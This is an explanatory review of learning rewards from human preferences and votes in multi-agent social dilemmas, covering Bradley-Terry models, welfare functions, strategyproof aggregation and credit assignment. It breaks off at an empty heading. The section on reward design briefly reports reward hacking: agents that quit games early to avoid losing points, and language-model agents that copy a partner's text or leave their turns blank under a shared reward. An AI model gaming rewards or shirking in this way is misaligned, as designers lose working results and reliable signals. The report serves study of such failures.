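# Learning rewards from human preferences and votes in multi-agent systems and social dilemmas

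## Rewards, preferences and social dilemmas

Preference-based reward learning trains artificial agents on people's judgements of behaviour instead of a score that a programmer writes in advance. Early work focused on single agents, such as a simulated robot or a video game player. In a multi-agent system, several agents learn together, and each one's results depend on what the others do. The method is harder to apply there because the people involved may want different things, and because behaviour that benefits each agent individually may leave all of them worse off.

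### Games with several learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The usual theory has one learner and treats everything else as a fixed environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this leaves no room for a second agent that also adapts, and proposed Markov games as a wider framework. He studied the case of two agents with opposed goals, but the definition covers any number of agents.

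A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all players together. Each player also has its own reward function, which depends on everyone's actions, so an agent's earnings are partly in other hands. A policy $\pi_i$ tells player $i$ how likely it should be to take each action, given what it observes. When all the policies run, they produce a trajectory, the record of states and actions in an episode. A player's return is the sum of its rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

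$$V_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_{1,t},\dots,a_{n,t})\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight of later rewards falls.

For one agent in a fixed environment, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. With several agents, a player has only a best response, the policy with the highest expected return given the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its own policy alone. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures the distance from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain from such a change. The sum is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Although an equilibrium is stable, every player may dislike its outcome.

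In a social dilemma, players have a reason to defect even though they would all do better if they all cooperated. For two players who each cooperate or defect, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the dilemma using four payoffs: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $S$ for cooperating with a defector and $T$ for defecting against a cooperator. The game is a dilemma if $R>P$, $R>S$, $2R>T+S$ and at least one of $T>R$ (greed) or $P>S$ (fear) holds. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$, meets both the greed and fear conditions. Leibo and colleagues also argued that in a game with many steps, no single move counts as cooperation. Walking towards an apple may be greedy or harmless depending on what comes before and after it, so they label whole policies as cooperating or defecting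 and compute the four payoffs from the returns those policies earn. In preference learning, someone judging cooperation likewise has to see enough of an episode to recognise it.

### The public goods game in numbers

The public goods game is a social dilemma for any number of players. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used a version with four. Suppose that each player holds 10 coins and decides how many to pay into a common fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally among the four, whether or not they paid in. A player who contributes $c_i$ coins therefore ends the round with

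$$10-c_i+\frac{1.6}{4}\,(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4).$$

| Players who contribute all 10 coins | Each contributor ends with | Each defector ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

Each coin put in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, split equally among the four players. The contributor gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them, so the group gains 0.6. These amounts are the same whatever the others contribute, so each player's best response is always to keep every coin. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom row, where each player ends with 10 coins instead of the 16 they would have if everyone contributed everything. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total, and above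 4 in this game, contributors would get back more than they put in.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition of a dilemma to $N$ players by comparing what one more cooperator and one more defector would earn for each number of other cooperators. The table shows greed, because a lone defector earns 22 but would earn 16 by contributing, and fear, because a lone contributor earns 4 but would earn 10 by defecting.

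People do not play the equilibrium from the first round. Koster and colleagues ran the game for ten rounds at a time with 756 participants in groups of four, some with equal and some with unequal endowments. Under equal sharing, contributions fell over the rounds, as in earlier experiments.

### Why a reward is harder to write for several agents

Even a single agent's reward is difficult to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases in which agents collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid losing points. This is called reward hacking, where the agent scores highly on the written reward but fails to do what the designer intended. With several agents, the designer must also decide how each agent's reward should depend on how well the others do, and each of the obvious choices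 has a known defect.

The simplest choice is to reward each agent for its own earnings. In the public goods game, an agent that maximizes this reward keeps its coins. In Gathering, a two-player game that Leibo and colleagues built, each agent earned 1 point per apple and could fire a beam that removed its rival for a while. Firing earned no points, but the agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce. Language models behave similarly under this kind of training, even though they tend to cooperate at the start. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of open models on three two-player dilemmas, rewarding each copy for its own payoff. Average rewards ended at the level of greedy play in all three. In one of the games, the players first exchange messages about how much each values a pile of coins.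 The trained agents reported their values honestly but then claimed all the coins.

A designer can instead give every agent the group's total. This removes the motive to defect, because each coin paid in now raises every agent's reward by 0.6. But the shared reward doesn't show who contributed. In the table's second row, all four agents would receive 58, including the one that paid nothing. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) describes how an idle agent gets more reward than its work deserves and has little reason to improve, while a diligent one gets a poor signal for good actions because idle agents lower the total. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) attributes it to agents being unable to work out their own share in the joint result. Hughes and colleagues say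 this problem is why simply optimising group reward fails in the kind of dilemmas they study.

The problem persists in systems of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a planning agent and a reasoning agent that shared a single reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised the planner's text or left its turn blank. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 after training. That difference is about three problems, so the score alone is weak evidence. Their direct measurement of how much each agent's text influenced the next step is stronger evidence. They also found that the training formula contributed to the problem by favouring conversations with fewer turns. Correcting the formula reduced the problem but did not eliminate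 it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) makes the related point that uniform credit gives a decisive message the same weight as routine ones.

Training on a shared reward can also leave agents open to exploitation by agents they did not train with. Piche and colleagues trained one set of agents on summed rewards in the coin-valuing game. When these agents played among themselves, each earned 49.9 a round, close to the maximum. But the summed reward had taught them to cooperate unconditionally, and against agents trained on selfish rewards they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6. Two selfish agents playing each other earned only 27.5 each.

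Between selfish and shared rewards lie formulas that add a concern for fairness. Hughes and colleagues took one from behavioural economics:

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ penalises an agent for falling behind the others and $\beta$ for getting ahead of them. After trying a range of values, Hughes and colleagues had their strongest results at $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$, in two grid-world games where agents could also fine one another. Those weights do not deter defection in the one-round public goods game. A player there who withholds a coin while the others contribute gains 0.6 but moves one coin ahead of each of them, which incurs a penalty of $\beta$. Contributing becomes the better choice only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.6. Even then, universal defection remains an equilibrium, because a lone contributor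 falls behind and incurs the $\alpha$ penalty as well. This does not contradict the original results, which came from games of many steps. In those games, agents averse to falling behind produced cooperation by fining defectors, while agents averse to getting ahead could produce it without fines in some dilemmas, if there were enough of them. Someone therefore has to choose weights that suit the game.

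Someone also has to choose a definition of fairness. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a different formula, with one parameter for selfishness and another for equality. They reported higher and more equal rewards than the inequity-averse agents achieved in the same two games. We can't tell from either experiment whether a group of people would want its agents to give envy a weight of 5, or any weight. Koster and colleagues likewise worry that values researchers build in beforehand may tilt a system towards the researchers' own preferences.

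### Learning a reward from comparisons

The alternative is to ask people. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the idea of inferring an agent's objective from comparisons between behaviours goes back to two independent papers from 2011. Most later work builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which involves a single agent and no social dilemma.

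In their procedure, the agent acts in its environment, and the system cuts its trajectories into clips of one to two seconds. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. From these preference labels, a neural network called the reward model learns to assign a reward to each step so that the clips people chose have higher totals. The agent then trains on these rewards as if they came from the environment. As its behaviour changes, people judge new clips and the cycle repeats. All of the steps run continuously, so the agent never has to wait for an answer.

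To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also resembles the rating system for chess players. If clip 1 has total score $s_1$ and clip 2 has $s_2$, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}.$$

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring clip has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 3, it has 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When the difference is 1, a choice of the higher-scoring clip adds 0.31 to the training loss (the negative logarithm of 0.73), while a choice of the other clip adds 1.31 and pushes the two scores towards each other. Because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, Christiano and colleagues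 assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. If the clips have equal length, adding 5 to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount and changes no predicted choice. Comparisons therefore leave an additive constant undetermined, and Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to have an average of zero. The unknown constant is harmless for one agent in episodes of fixed length. It matters more when several agents have separately fitted scores, because the labels then don't determine whether an agent with a score of 4 is better off than another with a score of 3, and a fairness formula like the one above needs that comparison.

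The method required little human labour. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical query, and the experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For the simulated robots, 700 human answers replaced the usual reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran versions in which a program answered each query by consulting the task's true reward. Such simulated labels are a fair test of whether the method can recover a known reward, but they provide no information about what people want or how much they disagree.

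That limit also applies to social dilemmas. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used the Bradley-Terry model, among other methods, to fit a reward to ranked trajectories of two agents harvesting from a shared apple tree. They found that combining the learned reward with individual reward led to fewer collapses of the resource. However, the ranking came from a metric that combines consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the delay between meals, so the learned reward was still based on values that researchers had specified.

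### Training the players or training the rule

Human judgement can be used to train either the players in a multi-agent system or the rule that governs them. In their 2024 work on Markov games, Zhang and colleagues fit a reward for each agent to labels on pairs of trajectories. The agents then pursue this learned reward instead of their original payoffs. Koster and colleagues used votes to shape the rule for allocating a common fund. Their players still want coins, but the rule changes how many coins a given contribution brings back. For instance, if the fund paid each player 1.6 times what that player had put in, every contributed coin would earn its owner a net 0.6, and a selfish player would contribute everything.

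Whether to change the players' reward or the rules of the game depends largely on who the players are. A developer can retrain artificial agents on a new reward but can't retrain human players, so with humans the only option is to change the rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, as the multi-agent counterpart of reward design. Training a rule also requires asking people a different kind of question. Someone judging conduct can watch a recording and say which behaviour was better, whereas the voters in Koster and colleagues' experiments had to play under both rules before they could choose between them.

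## Choosing who judges and what they compare

Before collecting preference labels, a designer has to decide who will judge, what they will compare and which question they will answer. More labels can't fix a poor choice, because the reward model would only fit the wrong answers more closely.

### Judges and material

The judges can be people who play the game, like Koster and colleagues' voters, or outsiders who watch it, like Christiano and colleagues' contractors. Players know what it was like to play under a rule, including frustrations that a recording doesn't show, and they have to live with the result. That stake also gives them a reason to favour whatever pays them most. Observers have no coins at risk and can see every player at once, but they have to guess how much an unequal split bothered the players. They are also cheaper, since one person can label hundreds of recordings without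 playing a game.

A judge can give one label for the whole team or a separate label for each agent. A team label takes one answer per pair of episodes and yields a single reward for everyone. Like any shared reward, this doesn't show which agents deserve the credit. Separate labels do show this, but with four agents they take four answers per pair, and the judge has to distinguish each agent's conduct from the luck of having generous partners.

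Judges can compare single actions, whole episodes or the rules of the game. A single action is quick to judge, and the judgment identifies exactly what the agent should change. But one action often doesn't show whether an agent is cooperating, as Leibo and colleagues argued. A whole episode shows the consequences, but training then has to spread one judgment over all its steps. Comparing rules takes the most effort, since people have to play under each one before choosing. Their answers then reflect how players change their behaviour when the rule changes, which a recording of fixed behaviour can't show.

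A program can also stand in for the judge. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) tried to reduce the number of labels needed by first training the reward model on poor behaviour marked with the lowest reward. They used simulated judges to test this on all 36 combinations of nine robot tasks and four learning algorithms, while their study with real people had 16 participants. They consider simulated judges efficient and easy to control, but regard tests with real people as essential because algorithms in earlier work gave different results with simulated and human feedback. In a social dilemma, whoever programs the judge also has to decide whether it favours its own earnings, the group's or a mix of the two.

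### When the dilemma survives the question

Suppose the players in the four-player public goods game compare pairs of rounds, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with coins as the scores.

If each player answers the question "In which round did I earn more?", the reward fitted to those answers will be that player's own earnings plus a constant. An agent trained on this reward loses 0.6 for each coin it contributes, so it keeps everything. The dilemma remains, even though real people supplied all the data. If the question is instead "In which round did the group earn more?", every agent's reward is the group total. Each coin contributed raises that reward by 0.6, so contributing everything is the best response whatever the others do.

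Both questions have the same answer for some pairs of rounds. A round in which everyone contributes beats one in which nobody does, since each player earns 16 instead of 10 and the group earns 64 instead of 40. The answers differ when a round in which everyone contributes is compared with one in which a single player defects. The defector earns 22 instead of 16, but the group's total drops from 64 to 58. If all four players had contributed the same amount within each round, it would be impossible to tell from the labels which question the judges had answered.

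A vaguer question, such as "Which round was better?", leaves judges to decide how much other people's earnings matter. If a judge counts a coin earned by someone else as worth $\lambda$ of a coin earned by the judge, one more coin contributed by the judge changes the score by

$$-0.6+1.2\,\lambda .$$

Contributing is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is more than 0.5. The designer wouldn't know the judges' values of $\lambda$ beforehand, and some could be above 0.5 and others below it.

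Asking judges about the group's total earnings removes the dilemma but ignores how those earnings are divided. If all four players contribute 5 coins, each ends with 13 and the total is 52. Judges asked which round earned the group more would rank this below the round with a lone defector, where the total is 58 but the defector has 22 and the others have 12 each. A designer who wants agents to care about equality therefore has to ask judges how evenly the earnings are divided.

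### What people report when they choose

Even when the question is clear, a choice between two clips can mean different things. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward collected within each clip, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge how well the agent acted. In one of their examples, the first clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, while the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward and the crash into the wall happens after the first clip ends. Knox and colleagues suspected that most readers would still prefer the second.

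They measure the quality of play by regret, the expected return that an agent gives up by not acting optimally. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest available after taking action $a$ there. The regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

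$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

A clip of perfect play has zero regret, and each mistake increases the regret. Luck doesn't affect it, so an agent that takes a good bet and loses still has zero regret.

Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. Given unlimited labels on every possible pair of clips, fitting the model recovers a reward with the same optimal policies as the reward behind the judge's answers. This is because clips with zero regret rank above all others, and a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal.

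Preferences based on partial return may not reveal which action is best. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning 11. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. A judge who always picks the clip with the higher total reward will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse it, but the judge's ranking would be the same. A judge using regret would prefer both gambling clips, even the losing one, to the safe clip when the prize was 11, and would prefer the safe clip when the prize was 9.

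If judges make occasional mistakes, how often they do so helps show how far apart two clips are, which can solve the problem in this example. It doesn't help when episodes can differ in length, because comparisons leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined, and that constant can then reverse which behavior the reward favors. In a maze where each step costs 1 point, an agent should leave quickly. If the fitted reward is 2 points higher per step, each step earns 1 point and the agent should never leave.

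To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had designed the game's rewards, they could calculate both the partial return and the regret of every clip. On answers held back for testing, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the answer a person chose a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual answers well, though regret did better. When the researchers trained rewards on small portions of the data, the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than partial return, while both models produced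 it with large portions.

This evidence comes from a game with one agent. With several agents, "optimal play" is undefined until someone specifies what the other agents do and whose earnings count. In the public goods game, contributing a coin has a regret of 0.6 if the judge measures play by the agent's own earnings, and zero if by the group's. The choice of model also affects how judges rate a cooperator whom the others exploit. A lone contributor ends with 4 coins, so a judge who looks at that player's outcome will mark the clip down, even though a judge assessing how well the contributor played for the group would find no fault.

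Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge an action by what they believe the agent can do afterwards, rather than by assuming optimal play. Their formula therefore replaces the optimal policy with the one the judge imagines. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car is clumsy, a label favouring that road could send it over the edge. When they changed participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities in a study, the participants' preferences changed significantly. Judges of a social dilemma would also need beliefs about the other agents, since whether cooperation makes sense may depend on how reliable those agents are.

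A designer can try to get people to answer as a preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this in single-agent tasks: displaying each clip's partial return or regret, training people to apply one of these measures, and changing only the question. Displaying the numbers and training people both brought answers close to the intended model. However, a designer can display the numbers only if the true reward is already known. Trained participants also stopped following one of the models when they moved to a new game, possibly because of fatigue. Changing the question helped too, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings, so careful wording doesn't guarantee that judges will answer as the algorithm assumes.

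### Combining judges who disagree

When judges want different things, a designer can pool their labels and fit one reward model, or fit a model for each judge and then combine them. Pooling hides the disagreement, as *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows with an example of two equal groups and three options. One group values A at 1, B at ½ and C at 0, while the other values C at 1, B at ½ and A at 0. In the pooled labels, each option beats each of the others half the time. The fitted model therefore gives all three the same score, and the designer can't use it to identify B as the compromise.

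Models fitted separately keep this information, but they need a rule for turning several values into one, which economists call a social welfare function. If $v_m$ is the value of a policy to judge $m$, and there are $M$ judges, three common choices are

$$W_{\text{utilitarian}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m v_m,\qquad W_{\text{Nash}}=\Big(\prod_m v_m\Big)^{1/M},\qquad W_{\text{egalitarian}}=\min_m v_m.$$

Utilitarian welfare counts equal gains equally, whoever receives them. Nash welfare multiplies the judges' values, so a low value for one judge lowers the whole product. Egalitarian welfare considers only the worst-off judge, and a refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off, and so on. In the example with two groups, Nash and egalitarian welfare both choose B. The utilitarian average is ½ for every option, so utilitarian welfare ranks them all equally even with perfect information.

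With three judges, the functions can each choose a different option. Suppose the judges score three rules for dividing a shared fund as follows.

| Rule | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 100 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.7 | 144 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 4 |

X is best under utilitarian welfare, Y under Nash welfare, and Z under leximin. The three functions weigh one judge's loss against another's gain differently, so more preference labels wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

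The result can also depend on numbers that the labels leave undetermined. Adding 10 to every score in the table changes none of the judges' predicted choices, but the products become 4,400 for X, 3,744 for Y and 2,744 for Z, so Nash welfare now chooses X. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant in advance and acknowledge that a different one may lead to a different policy. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of functions that avoids this particular problem:

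$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward to judge $i$ and $N$ is the number of judges. Park and colleagues define the function as the plain average when $\alpha$ is 0, and it approaches the lowest reward as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards no longer affects the choice, but adding it to only one judge's rewards still can, unless $\alpha$ is 0. The plain average, however, gives more influence to a judge who answers consistently than to one who cares just as much but makes more mistakes, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the more consistent judge larger differences between scores.

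Fitting a model for each judge also leaves fewer labels per model. Both groups of researchers reduce this problem by assuming that all the judges' rewards depend on the same features, so they can use everyone's labels to learn the features, and only the weights differ from judge to judge. Park and colleagues also consider sorting judges into clusters and fitting one model to each. Using fewer clusters gives each model more data but hides more of the differences between judges in the same cluster.

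### Judges who misreport

Judges who know how a designer will combine their answers may gain by exaggerating. Park and colleagues describe judges who each divide 100% of their support between two answers. One judge splits it 60 to 40 in favour of the first answer, and all the others split it 20 to 80. The combining rule takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If everyone is honest, the lowest figures are 20 and 40, and the result is 33 to 67. But if the lone judge claims a split of about 87 to 13, the lowest figures become 20 and 13, and the result is 60 to 40, which is that judge's true preference. The exaggeration works no matter how many other judges there are.

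People have manipulated real learning systems this way. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by feeding it extreme examples. Judges may also misreport with good intentions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach it norms they thought it should have.

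*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) analyses how much damage such behaviour can do. It calls a method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by answering untruthfully, whatever the others do. Existing methods for diverse preferences, including the one from Zhong and colleagues, are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare, defined as the policy's average value to all labellers. The proof uses a case in which one labeller strongly disagrees with the rest and pretends to care about a feature of behaviour that matters to nobody. This gives the labeller so much influence that the learned policy is worth almost nothing to the group.

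With $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one labeller or always choose between the same two options. Suppose there are ten labellers and the method always follows the first. The first labeller's favourite policy is worth 1 to them and 0 to the other nine, while another policy is worth 0.99 to the first labeller and 1 to everyone else. The method picks the favourite, which has an average value of 0.1, although the other policy averages nearly 1. Choosing between two fixed options is no better if both are worth nothing to anyone.

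The theorem is not a problem when there are only two options to begin with. A player choosing between two allocation rules has no reason to vote for the one they like less, as long as voting for a rule makes it more likely to be selected. The lottery that Koster and colleagues used meets this condition. This protection weakens if voters know that their votes will also train future rules, because they are then influencing a choice among many rules.

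To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). They assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as total earnings or inequality. The algorithm uses each person's labels to estimate their weights, along with a range of other plausible weights. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers. To account for uncertainty in the weights, it scores each policy by the least favourable set of medians that the plausible weights could produce, then picks the policy with the highest score.

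The median limits what labellers can achieve by exaggerating. Suppose five labellers give equality weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one claims 50 instead, the average jumps from 3 to 12, but the median stays at 3. That labeller could move the median only by claiming a weight below 3, which would lower it further from the 5 they want.

Misreporting can still pay slightly, because the weights are only estimates. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. If everyone answers truthfully, the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of the order of

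$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ arises because a median differs from an average, and it becomes small only with many labellers. The other term reflects errors in the estimated weights and grows with the number of labellers. For both to vanish, the number of comparisons per labeller has to grow faster than $k^2$. The guarantee is therefore weak for a small panel of judges, and expensive for a large one.

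It also rests on strong assumptions. Each labeller's comparisons must be informative about every policy the algorithm might choose, because a false report could push training towards any of them. The available policies must also let the average level of each feature vary independently of the others, so that the possible combinations fill a box, or hyperrectangle. Social dilemmas can easily violate this condition. If the features are the four players' earnings in the public goods game, any one player can earn up to 22 coins, but no policy gives all four players 22, because the group can earn at most 64 in total.

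Another option is to charge judges in a way that discourages misreporting. In a scheme from Park and colleagues, each judge pays for the harm their report causes, measured by how much further it moves the result from the other judges' stated opinions. Reporting truthfully is then each judge's best strategy, whatever the others do. However, someone must have the power to collect the money, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

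Judges may also have reason to be honest if their choices affect them directly. Fickinger and colleagues studied people who teach a robot by performing a task and earn rewards for their own work. If those rewards matter enough compared with what the robot does later, honesty becomes the best strategy under any method of combining the demonstrations. Smaller rewards also help. In a vote with three voters and three options, a voter could gain by lying for a third of the possible preferences. When voters also benefited directly from the option they voted for, with the same weight as the benefit from the winning option, the share fell to a ninth. This supports using participants as judges, provided that each person's choice affects them apart from its effect on training.

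## Fitting a reward model to judgements of joint behaviour

After people have compared some episodes, the designer has to turn their answers into a reward for each agent. The most direct way is to extend Christiano and colleagues' procedure to several agents, by fitting a reward model to the labels and then training the agents on its predictions. But a label applies to the agents' joint behaviour over a whole episode, so it doesn't show which agent or moment was responsible for it.

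### The two phases

Zhang and colleagues carried out both phases offline, using a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each item in their data consists of two trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and a label $y_i$ for each agent $i$. The label is 1 if the first trajectory was better for that agent and −1 if the second was. A neural network takes the state and one agent's action and predicts that agent's reward for the step. Adding up these predictions along a trajectory gives a total $R_i(\tau)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for one pair of trajectories and $m$ agents is

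$$L_{\text{label}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma\big(y_i\,[R_i(\tau)-R_i(\tau')]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Each agent's label adds its own term to the loss. If the network's totals match agent 1's label but contradict agent 2's, training will mostly change the predictions for agent 2.

In the second phase, the agents learn policies from the predicted rewards. Zhang and colleagues first standardise these rewards, subtracting their mean $\bar r$ and dividing by their standard deviation $s_r$, and then add them up across agents. At each step, the team receives

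$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{r_i(s,a_i)-\bar r}{s_r}+\beta\log\pi_b(s,a).$$

The last term comes from a second network, trained to imitate the recorded play. It estimates the probability $\pi_b$ that the recorded agents would take the joint action $a$ in state $s$. When this probability is low, its logarithm is strongly negative, which discourages the new agents from behaviour that the labels barely cover.

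Zhang and colleagues then train the agents with a value-decomposition network (VDN), which estimates the future value of each agent's possible actions and adds the agents' values to predict the team's return. After training, each agent can choose its highest-valued action without consulting the others.

### Dividing credit between agents

Suppose two agents can each carry boxes or stand idle, and judges give one label for the whole team. The judges compare episodes in which both agents carry with episodes in which neither does, and prefer the carrying episodes 95% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a difference of about 3 points in the team's total score.

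Those 3 points could be split between agents 1 and 2 as (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1.5, 1.5), and each split would fit the labels equally well because the formula uses only the total. Dividing the total between the agents is called credit assignment, and more labels on the same two kinds of episode would not help with it.

The choice of split affects training because it determines what the model predicts for episodes in which only one agent carries. Under (3, 0), an episode in which agent 1 works alone scores 3, the same as one in which both work. Agent 2 can then stop working without lowering the team's predicted reward. This recreates the lazy agent problem, even though the judges never said that agent 2's work was worthless.

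Asking the judges to compare an episode in which only agent 1 carries with one in which both agents are idle could reveal the split. They should prefer the first 95% of the time if the split is (3, 0), 82% if it is (1.5, 1.5) and 50% if it is (0, 3). However, recordings of skilled agents who always work together contain neither kind of episode.

Sometimes no split is correct. If each box needs two carriers, one agent alone achieves nothing and the pair earns 3 points. A reward model that adds a score for agent 1's action to a score for agent 2's can't represent this unless the state shows what the other agent is doing, for instance that the other agent is already holding its end of the box.

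### Dividing credit over time

The reward model also has to divide a trajectory's total reward among its steps. A total of 3 over three steps could be 1 point at each step or all 3 points at the last one, and the label loss would be the same. Zhang and colleagues found that rewards fitted to labels alone tended to fall mostly on a few steps, which gives agents little guidance about their actions at the other steps.

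They also found that the model can rely on features that merely accompany expert play. Skilled teams often start an episode with a fixed routine, such as particular moves or messages. Because the routine appears in the episodes that win comparisons, the model can predict the labels by rewarding it, even if it contributes nothing to the result. Agents trained on that reward could learn the routine without learning the skills that usually follow it.

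To counter both faults, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on changes in predicted reward between adjacent steps:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big\lVert r(s_h,a_h)-r(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $r$ is the list of all the agents' predicted rewards at a step, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the variance of the predicted rewards adjusts the penalty to their scale. Before this adjustment, the sequence (0, 0, 3) has a penalty of 9 because it jumps once, by 3 points, while (1, 1, 1) has no penalty.

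The penalty also discourages rewarding an opening routine, since the reward would have to drop when the routine ended. It would be less effective against rewarding a feature that distinguishes experts throughout the episode, such as a style of movement. It also doesn't solve credit assignment between agents, because giving agent 1 a point at every step and agent 2 nothing involves no jumps and so isn't penalized.

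### What happened without the penalty

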